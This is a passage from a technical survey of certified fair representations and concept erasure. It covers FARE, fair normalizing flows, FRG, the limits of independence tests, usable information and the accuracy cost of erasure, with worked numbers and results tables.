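1. It bounds how common each protected group is in the population, using training data.
2. For each cell, it computes an upper limit on how accurately anyone could guess the group from that cell, using held-out validation data.
3. It averages these limits over the cells, weighted by how often each cell occurs in a test sample, and adds a Hoeffding margin.

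The first two steps use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are exact confidence intervals for a proportion. Jovanović and colleagues allow a 0.5% risk of error in the first step, 4% in the second and 0.5% in the third. If S is the final result, then with at least 95% confidence, every downstream classifier has a demographic parity gap of at most 2S − 1.

In the three cells above, the more common class makes up 55.6%, 53.8% and 55.6% of the cell. With 10,000 examples in both the validation and test samples, and class frequencies known to be equal, the upper limits are about 57.4%, 56.0% and 58.2%. Their weighted average is 57.1%, which gives a certified gap of about 0.14.

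The theorem requires that the encoder be fixed before validation and that the examples be drawn independently from the population on which people will use it. The 95% confidence applies to each certificate separately, so someone who trains many encoders and publishes the one with the lowest certificate would need fresh data or a stricter confidence level.

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on two data sets. On census data, the task was to predict whether income exceeded $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. On the Health data set, it was to predict a score of serious illness, with age over 60 as the protected attribute. For one encoder on the Health data, a neural network predicted the illness score with 79.3% accuracy and a gap of 26.2%, while the certified upper bound on the gap was 39.1%. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representations, half of them to be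 as unfair as possible. Some had much larger gaps than the first network, but all stayed below 39.1%. By the formula above, no classifier can predict the age group from this encoder's output with more than about 69.6% balanced accuracy.

The income data show how the certificate depends on the settings. The measured gap in this table is for a classifier trained to predict income, not for the worst possible classifier.

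| Tree settings | Most cells allowed | Task accuracy | Measured gap | Certified gap | Accuracy ceiling for any adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 51.4% |
| Favor fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 54.1% |
| Favor accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 | 56.9% |
| Favor accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 | 65.2% |

The last certificate is loose partly because these trees allow leaves with as few as 10 examples and set aside only 10% of the training data for validation. The trees that favor fairness require at least 1,000 examples per leaf and set aside half.

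### Fair Normalizing Flows: computable densities

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, keep continuous outputs and make their probability densities computable. A *normalizing flow* is an invertible neural network. Its output density at a point z is the input density at the point that maps to z, multiplied by a factor for how much the network stretches or compresses space there. The best possible adversary uses both groups' densities at z to guess the more likely group.

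The method trains one flow per group so that the two output distributions overlap as much as possible. In one of the paper's examples, one group's points lie around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the other group's around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). If one flow leaves its points unchanged and the other reverses both signs, the groups coincide exactly. Like QLEACE, the method needs everyone's concept value, because that value determines which flow to apply.

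The total variation distance has no useful gradient for training, so Balunović and colleagues instead minimize the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, which is smooth and bounds the distance. They then estimate the distance from samples of each group's density. By their formula, estimating it to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 87,000 samples per group, which a density model can generate with little compute.

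The difficult part is that they also have to estimate the input density. They prove that if each group's estimated density is within ε/2 of the true one in total variation, then the true distance between the outputs is at most the computed distance plus ε. They acknowledge that ε is often impossible to compute. The certificate is therefore exact for the estimated densities but uncertain for the real population.

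They tested whether it held on Adult, a set of real census data, against three methods that train an encoder to defeat an adversary. The stronger adversaries are larger networks or use extra preprocessing.

| Method | Task accuracy | Adversary of the kind used in training | Stronger adversary | Certified ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% | none |
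| LAFTR | 86.1% | 72.1% | 84.6% | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.4% | – | 59.6% | 61.1% |

MaxEnt-ARL seemed to hide the sensitive attribute completely when tested with the kind of adversary it was trained against, but a different kind could recover almost all of it. The flows reduced task accuracy by less than two points, and the adversary's accuracy came within 1.6 points of the ceiling, which suggests that the density estimates were good. Balunović and colleagues had made the estimation easier by dropping uninformative features and dividing the continuous features of Adult into categories.

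For categorical data, the best pair of one-to-one maps matches the two groups' possible inputs in order of probability. The three cells above are already in that order, so no pair of one-to-one maps can bring the distance between the groups below 0.10. A randomized eraser could reach zero by splitting cells, as in the couplings of "How much information can survive perfect erasure".

### FRG: a test with a chosen threshold

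FARE and the flows report whatever certificate results from training. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) introduces FRG, a framework that lets the user choose the largest acceptable gap, ε, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, δ. FRG trains a candidate encoder on one part of the data and tests it on another. If an upper confidence bound on the gap is at most ε, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It never tests a second candidate on the same data, because with repeated attempts a bad encoder would eventually pass by chance.

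The 2023 version of FRG tests mutual information, using a theorem that a classifier can have a large gap only if the representation contains a certain minimum of information about the attribute. FRG accepts an encoder if a computable upper bound on this information is small enough, which guarantees with confidence 1 − δ that no classifier has a gap above ε. The guarantee is very conservative. On Adult with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, it allowed an information level of only 0.0044. The measured gap stayed near zero, far below the permitted 0.2, and income predictions were poor.

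Luo and colleagues therefore relaxed the threshold. For a stricter ε of 0.08 on Adult, they raised it to 0.32, more than 70 times the original value. The measured gap then exceeded ε in at most 10% of trials on both Adult and a set of face photographs, but they acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, replace the information bound with an adversary, a network trained to predict the attribute. On held-out data, they compute a confidence interval for the difference between the adversary's rates of positive predictions for the two groups, and accept the encoder if the whole interval lies within ±ε. Their theorem guarantees a gap of at most ε for every downstream classifier, with confidence 1 − δ, *if the adversary is the best possible one*.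 It also assumes that the examples are independent and that there are enough of them for a t-test.

The FRG experiments used Adult, Health and California census data, with 20 trials per setting and δ = 0.1. The gap stayed within ε in at least 90% of trials, including when the downstream task was to predict the attribute itself. FRG returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. Six competing methods either exceeded the limit more often or predicted less well. FARE also kept its gaps small, but its certificates were often several times larger than the ε the user wanted.

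The tighter numbers come from the weaker assumption about adversaries. If training fails to find the best adversary, the test shows only that this particular network does badly, as an ordinary probe would. Training failed in this way for the gender probe in Gemma-3-12B after LEACE. The test also uses only 20 trials, so a method that broke the limit 20% of the time would still show two or fewer failures about one time in five.

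### Bounds that are narrower or looser

Several recent guarantees resemble these certificates but cover less. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) limits how much information about the attribute any logistic regression can extract, but deliberately lets the representation keep that information in a form other classifiers could use. *FairSplit* bounds the parity gap of any predictor by a multiple of the square root of the HSIC between its outputs and the attribute. The bound is exact for two equally common groups, but it has to be recomputed for each predictor.

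*Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (2024) does cover every adversary. For an attribute with two values, it proves that accuracy is at most

1 − H / (2 · log₂(6/H)),

where H is the uncertainty about the attribute, in bits, that remains given the representation. If the representation is independent of a balanced attribute, H is 1 and the formula gives a ceiling of 80.7%, although the true one is 50%. For the three cells, H is 0.993 and the formula gives 80.9% instead of 55%. Solving for the error rate whose binary entropy equals H gives a much sharper ceiling of 55.1%, but either calculation requires H, which is hard to estimate for high-dimensional representations.

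*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a model still produces a picture of a concept it was supposed to unlearn. The bound is the sum of an upper limit on failures in handling the prompt and an upper limit on failures in generating the image. A low value means the model rarely produces pictures of the concept, but the bound does not limit what a classifier could predict from the model's internal representations.

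### What the restriction costs

FARE's best task accuracy came within 1.5 points of a classifier trained on the original features, and its trees take seconds to train, compared with 19 minutes for the flows on the same data. These figures are for a task the encoder knew about during training. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, point out that a producer can do well on such a test by publishing only the predicted answer, a single bit. Only four classifiers are possible on one bit (always yes, always no, the bit and its opposite), so certification is easy, but the bit is useless for any unrelated task.

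Performance on new tasks can drop severely. Jovanović and colleagues predicted medical conditions from FARE representations whose certified gap was 0.12. For the same conditions, Pouget and colleagues report how well one can predict without erasure and how well one does by always giving the more common answer. The experiments were separate, so small differences between their results mean little.

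| Condition | Always the common answer | FARE, certified gap 0.12 | No erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTHSPIN | 67.9% | 69.5% | 79.4% |
| METAB3 | 65.1% | 66.1% | 78.4% |
| MSC2a3 | 61.9% | 63.0% | 78.4% |

At this level of protection, FARE kept almost nothing useful for these tasks. Weaker certificates preserve more. For example, FARE reached 74.4% accuracy on ARTHSPIN with a certified gap of 0.55. Pouget and colleagues likewise found that, across methods, accuracy fell on tasks only weakly related to the training task, and that methods whose objective relied less on the training task transferred better.

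Flows are invertible within each group and transfer well. On the Health data, they reduced the distance between age groups from 0.99 to 0.31, which lowers the maximum accuracy of predicting age group from 99.5% to 65.5% under the estimated densities. Task accuracy stayed at 73.8% on MSC2a3 and fell from 75.4% to 73.1% on METAB3. The flows lose more accuracy when the task correlates strongly with the attribute. On crime data, reducing the distance from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy by 16 points.

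### Language-model representations

No published certificate of this kind appears to exist for language-model representations. The theorem of Simai and colleagues requires independence in the whole population, and it does not certify any trained model. Luo and colleagues name concept erasure as a future use of FRG.

FARE's statistical procedure works for any encoder with finitely many outputs, so it could certify BERT vectors sorted into clusters. With 60,000 held-out biographies per gender, the Hoeffding calculation used for the three cells gives a margin of about 0.035 for 100 clusters and 0.11 for 1,000, which adds 1.7 and 5.4 points to the accuracy ceiling. But 100 clusters carry at most 6.6 bits per biography, and if they are chosen without regard to gender, men's and women's biographies would probably be distributed very differently across them. Jovanović and colleagues tried ordinary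 k-means clusters on census data, and both the measured and the certified gaps were much larger than with the fair trees.

Flows would require estimating each gender's density in 768 dimensions, and poor density estimates already limited the perfect erasure functions of Chowdhury and colleagues on word vectors. FRG could handle BERT vectors directly, but its certificate would depend on the strength of the adversary someone could train. Testing a sample for independence does not replace a certificate either (see "What blocks a guarantee against arbitrary nonlinear adversaries").

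### When the data change

A certificate applies only to the population the sample came from. Suppose that, after certification, class A in the three-cell example drifts from (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), while class B stays the same. The distance between the classes doubles to 0.20, and the ceiling rises to 60%. Even the 100,000-example certificate of 55.3% is then wrong, although the encoder has not changed.

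If each class's output distribution moves by at most η in total variation, the distance between the classes grows by at most 2η. A producer who could bound η could add 2η to the certificate, but the original sample gives no information about η. If only the class proportions change, the distance stays the same. Changes in the downstream labels don't affect the certificate, because it never uses them.

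When Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on California census data from 2015 and evaluated it on data from 2016, the results were somewhat worse. Luo and colleagues leave shifts in the features or the protected attribute to future work. A producer can recompute a certificate on fresh data with known attribute values, but cannot withdraw representations that others have already downloaded.

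## What blocks a guarantee against arbitrary nonlinear adversaries

Certificates exist for encoders with few outputs or computable densities, but not for the erasers that researchers apply to language-model representations. High dimensions and non-convex training are part of the reason. More fundamentally, an eraser can move every vector without losing any information, and no finite sample can confirm that the result is independent of the concept. Users may also not need full independence, and enforcing it can reduce accuracy too much for some tasks.

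### One-to-one erasers

Suppose an eraser r gives every input its own output. An adversary with unlimited computing power can then reconstruct x from r(x) and read the concept from x. Mutual information leads to the same conclusion. Processing X cannot add information about the concept, so I(r(X); Z) is at most I(X; Z). But X is also a function of r(X), so I(X; Z) is at most I(r(X); Z). The two are therefore equal:

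I(r(X); Z) = I(X; Z).

If erasure keeps every point distinct, an arbitrary nonlinear adversary can still recover the concept, no matter how far the vectors move or how badly trained probes do afterward. After three rounds of IGBP, the two rings are within a ten-millionth of each other, but every point still has its own position, so the points carry the same full bit about the concept as before.

MANCE has the same weakness, because its short steps usually leave neighboring vectors apart and nothing requires them to meet in later rounds.

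Inverting an eraser is easiest when the adversary can list the possible inputs. Anyone with the GloVe vectors and the eraser can erase every word's vector, store the results in a table, and look up the original word for any erased vector. This attack works against the kernelized game whenever its pre-image network gives different words different outputs. Biographies cannot be listed in advance, but an adversary who can run the eraser can train a network on pairs of erased and original vectors to approximate the inverse.

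### Deleting directions

A projection can preserve all the information in the representations even though it deletes part of every vector. It loses information if the data fill the whole space, but representations may occupy only a thin part of it. Suppose they lie on a smooth m-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space. An argument by Hassler Whitney shows that almost every projection onto 2m + 1 or more dimensions is one-to-one on that surface.

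The argument is a dimension count. Deleting a direction merges two points only if the line through them is parallel to that direction. Choosing two points on the m-dimensional surface takes 2m numbers, so the lines between them have at most a 2m-dimensional set of directions, while the full D-dimensional space has a (D − 1)-dimensional set. If D − 1 is larger than 2m, almost every direction is parallel to none of these lines, and deleting it merges no points. This step can be repeated until 2m + 1 dimensions remain. For example, a wire in four dimensions has a three-dimensional shadow that almost never crosses itself, although the shadow of a tangled wire on a wall usually does.

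Avitan and colleagues put the dimension of their gender data at 461 or less, so 923 dimensions are enough for a one-to-one projection. Deleting more than 4,400 typical directions from their largest model's 5,376-dimensional representations would therefore not merge any two points, and LEACE with CovMatch deletes only three. LEOPARD deletes many more, but if BERT's representations of the biographies had 74 dimensions or fewer, a typical projection from 768 dimensions to 150 would also keep all points distinct.

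The directions an eraser removes are not typical, however. If the men's and women's vectors differed only by a fixed shift, deleting the direction of that shift would merge the two groups completely, but no single direction can do this if the difference varies from one biography to the next. Real representations also lie only near a surface, so the inverse would be imprecise.

The inverse can be unstable as well. *Regularity of almost-surely injective projections in Euclidean spaces* (2023) constructs sets of points for which no linear projection onto a given number of dimensions has an inverse that meets a certain standard of stability. Points that are comparatively far apart can then have nearly identical projections, so a small rounding error could spoil the reconstruction. Whitney's argument therefore shows that information can survive a projection, but not that an adversary can easily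 extract it.

### Adding noise

An eraser can only hide a concept completely if inputs from different classes share outputs in the same proportions. Random noise helps with this when the classes are already close. Suppose that one can pair the women's erased vectors with the men's so that the average distance within a pair is δ. If the eraser then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, the total variation distance between the two groups is at most

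δ / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4 · δ/σ.

For the rings after three rounds of IGBP, δ is at most a ten-millionth. With σ = 0.01, the distance is at most 0.000004, so no adversary can exceed 50.0002% accuracy. The noise removes the bit that remained after IGBP and barely changes the angle.

Adding noise would also address the objection in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that trained networks such as FaRM and KRaM become only nearly non-invertible. Finding δ is hard because the pairing has to hold for the whole population, and in hundreds of dimensions a sample gives a poor estimate of how closely two distributions can be paired. If the classes are still far apart, the noise needed to hide the concept also hides the other information in the representations.

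### Small leaks in a test sample

Suppose that 2% of erased vectors reveal a balanced two-valued concept exactly and the rest reveal nothing. The best adversary classifies all of the 2% and half of the rest correctly, for an accuracy of 51%. On 2,400 test examples, the standard error of a chance classifier's accuracy is 1.02 percentage points, so this adversary's score would often be indistinguishable from chance. Detecting the leak reliably from accuracy alone takes about 15,500 examples. Among the 258,370 training biographies, a leak of this size would reveal the concept for more than 5,000 people.

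Part of the problem is that average accuracy can hide a leak confined to a few examples. About 48 of the 2,400 test examples would belong to the revealing 2%. A probe that recognized them would classify all 48 correctly, while random guessing would do so about once in 280 trillion attempts. Reporting accuracy on a probe's most confident predictions could reveal such leaks, but only if the probe has learned which examples to be confident about.

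### No test detects every dependence

Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020) prove a more general limit in *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests*. An independence test is *valid* at the 5% level if it raises a false alarm on at most 5% of samples from independent variables. For every valid test and every sample size, there are dependent variables that the test flags hardly more often than independent ones. This holds even for dependence above a fixed strength, as long as that strength is not too large.

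A test can miss dependence that oscillates rapidly. Let the representation be a number x between 0 and 1, with density 1 + ½cos(2πkx) in class A and 1 − ½cos(2πkx) in class B. For every whole number k, the best adversary is right about 66% of the time. Someone who knows k can detect the dependence with about 50 examples. But k can be arbitrarily large, and a test with a fixed number of examples cannot detect dependence at infinitely many frequencies at once.

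This applies to every method that relies on a sample to show independence. The Gaussian kernel in HSIC gives every frequency a positive weight, but the weights on high frequencies are tiny. The permutation test that Simai and colleagues ran never detected the remaining dependence in their autoencoder's codes with 1,000 tweets, but it often did with 5,000.

Akbari and colleagues explicitly assume that any dependence is smooth. This is reasonable for data that nobody has tampered with, but riskier for the output of a network trained to lower the HSIC, because training can succeed either by removing the dependence or by moving it into patterns that barely affect the HSIC.

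Smoothness assumptions do make testing possible, but they help much less in high dimensions. In the bound that Berrett and colleagues prove for smooth densities, the smallest dependence their test can reliably detect shrinks as

n^(−2s/(4s + d)),

where n is the number of examples, s the degree of smoothness and d the combined dimension of the two variables. With s = 2 and two one-dimensional variables, halving the detectable dependence takes about 5.7 times as many examples. With a 768-dimensional representation and a concept that is a single number, it takes about 3 × 10⁵⁸ times as many.

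Certificates work for encoders with few outputs partly because data with finitely many values need no smoothness assumption. But the number of values must stay small. Recording only the sign of each of 768 coordinates gives 2⁷⁶⁸ possible outputs. According to a result that Berrett and colleagues cite, the number of examples needed to detect dependence in the worst case grows as the two-thirds power of the number of possible outputs, reaching about 10¹⁵⁴ examples here.

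### Kernel tests in high dimensions

Kernel tests also lose power in high dimensions for much simpler kinds of dependence. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas et al., 2014) traces the mistaken belief that they work well there to how accurately the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can be estimated, since the bound on the estimation error is the same in every dimension. But if the MMD itself is close to zero, even an accurate estimate is of little use for detecting a difference.

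To compare dimensions fairly, Reddi and colleagues keep the information that separates the two distributions constant. In one of their examples, two Gaussian classes have variance 1 in every coordinate, and their means are a distance of 1 apart along one coordinate. The best adversary is right 69% of the time in any number of dimensions d. With the usual choice of bandwidth, based on the median distance between points, the squared MMD is approximately

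1 / (e(d + 2)), where e ≈ 2.718.

This is about 0.03 in 10 dimensions and 0.0005 in 768, which is 64 times smaller. In simulations by Reddi and colleagues, the tests lost power as the dimension increased, at every bandwidth they tried. The cascaded version of LEOPARD avoids this weakness by running LEACE first.

Differences in spread, which linear erasure leaves behind, are even harder to detect. When the classes differ only in the variance of one coordinate, the squared MMD shrinks roughly as 1/d² instead of 1/d. If the bandwidth is too small, the MMD can shrink exponentially with dimension. A low MMD or HSIC after erasure is therefore weak evidence by itself that the concept has been erased.

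*A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) reports that a test based on distance correlation, a close relative of HSIC, has only trivial power when two high-dimensional vectors depend on each other nonlinearly but their coordinates are uncorrelated. A concept is usually a single label rather than a high-dimensional vector, so this result does not carry over directly to erasure.

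Kernel tests are still useful, because with enough data they detect any fixed dependence, and a rejection is informative at any sample size. Running them on a few well-chosen coordinates, or on the output of a trained probe, avoids the loss of power from high dimensions. But a test on a few coordinates cannot rule out dependence in the others.

### Usable information

All the arguments so far assume an adversary with unlimited computing power, which no real adversary has. The information about gender that remains in a vector may do no harm if nobody can extract it. In that case, protection would not require independence.

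Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this idea precise. They choose a *predictive family* V, the set of models that the adversary may use, each of which turns an input into probabilities for the possible concept values. H_V(Z | X) is the lowest average log loss that any model in V achieves when it predicts Z from X, and H_V(Z) is the lowest it achieves without X. The usable information is

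I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X).

V-information equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible model. If V contains only logistic regressions, it is zero exactly when the concept is linearly guarded under cross-entropy loss.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Squaring the coordinates of the rings raises the usable information for logistic regression from zero to one bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA-encrypted messages. With unlimited computing power, anyone who has the public key can recover the original text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with any label. But a language-processing model can predict the label from the original text and almost nothing from the encrypted text. Neural representations can behave similarly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable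 Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

### Why encryption is not an eraser

Encrypting a whole representation would hide gender from every efficient adversary, but it would also hide occupation from recruiters. To keep occupation usable, an eraser would have to encrypt only the part that reveals gender, and anyone who could separate that part from the rest could delete it instead.

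Encryption also fails when the adversary can guess the input. If the encryption rule is public and deterministic, an adversary can encrypt the GloVe vector of every word and look for a match, even if computing the inverse is infeasible.

Proving that no efficient adversary can succeed is hard even in cryptography. Cryptography relies on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, and Xu and colleagues point out that their existence is an assumption. Proving that they exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Cryptographers instead show that breaking a scheme would require solving a specific problem that experts have long failed to solve efficiently. Nobody has such an argument for a neural network trained to defeat probes. The evidence that the network works is that a handful of probes failed,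 but an adversary can use a different model. Adversaries using a different kernel defeated the kernelized game, and adversaries using higher moments can defeat moment matching.

Xu and colleagues observed this with neural networks on three data sets from fairness research. They trained features to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of networks, then attacked the features with other families. The family used in training usually extracted the least information.

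A more modest goal is a guarantee against a stated family. Xu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the usable information measured on n examples differs from the true value by at most

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / n),

where R measures how flexible the family is and B limits the size of the log-probabilities. Suppose the models' probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, so B is about 4.6. With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.11 bits. That is roughly the information in a guess that is right 70% of the time, so even a measured value of zero would allow considerable leakage. The theorem also assumes that one has found the best model in the family, which training a neural network does not ensure.

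Such a guarantee would also apply only to adversaries with the stated resources. Someone who downloads a set of representations today can attack them years later with larger models.

### Why erasure can cost accuracy

Even a provably perfect eraser would lose useful information when the concept and the task are correlated. The limit H(X | Z) measures this loss in bits about the original vector. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) measures it in classification errors on a yes-or-no task. After perfect erasure, every classifier satisfies demographic parity, meaning it answers yes at the same rate in both groups. The paper proves that for any such classifier, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference between their *base rates*, the shares of each group for which yes is correct.

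To prove this, suppose the classifier answers yes for a share q of each group, and yes is correct for a share b₀ of one group and b₁ of the other. Then its error rates are at least |b₀ − q| in the first group and |b₁ − q| in the second. These error rates sum to at least |b₀ − b₁| for any q.

In the Adult census data, 67.3% of the people are men. 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn at least $50,000, a base-rate difference of 19.7 points. The table shows the lowest possible error rates for three values of q.

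| Share of yes answers in both groups | Errors among men | Errors among women | Overall errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 19.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| 21.2% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 31.0% | 0% | 19.7% | 6.4% |

Overall error is lowest when every mistake falls on women, the smaller group. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy could therefore choose the least even distribution of errors.

Partial erasure lowers the bound on the sum of the two error rates to the difference in base rates minus D, where D is the total variation distance between the groups' representations. For example, if every adversary is certified to reach at most 55% balanced accuracy, D is at most 0.10, so the two error rates on the Adult data must still add up to at least 9.7 points.

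Zhao and Gordon also trained a network on these data against an adversary that predicted sex. The next table gives the results for three weights on the adversary's loss. The last column is their lower bound for the measured parity gap.

| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap | Overall errors | Sum of the groups' error rates | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 0.8 points |
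| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 16.5 points |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 16.9 points |

They conclude that the results agree with their theory. The errors do stay above the bound, but the bound explains little of how much they grew. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 increased the bound by 0.4 points and the sum of the error rates by 6.5, so most of the added error came from the training method. The unedited classifier's errors already exceeded the 19.7 points that full parity requires. The bound restricts near-perfect classifiers, and a weaker one may satisfy it with little added error.

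### How much of the cost belongs to the model

For the biographies, which cover 28 occupations, the total variation distance between men's and women's occupations replaces the difference in base rates. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports a demographic parity gap of 0.57 before erasure, summed over the occupations, which corresponds to a distance of 0.285 between the predicted occupations of men and women. If their true occupations differ about as much, an occupation classifier that ignores gender could still reach about 86% accuracy.

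That is more than the roughly 80% that classifiers reach on unedited BERT representations, so the difference between men's and women's occupations does not alone require losses as large as those erasers have caused. The unavoidable loss may still be larger than the bound implies, because BERT may not contain enough other information to replace what erasure removes.

This fits the view of Akbari and colleagues that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned. But the part of the trade-off that comes from the labels stays the same no matter how good the model is.

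One way to avoid that part is to choose a different goal. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers *accuracy parity*, which requires equal error rates in both groups and allows a perfect classifier even when the base rates differ. However, accuracy parity does not require hiding the concept. On the Adult data, a perfect income classifier would satisfy accuracy parity, but 85% of the people it labeled as high earners would be men, compared with 67% of the whole data set.
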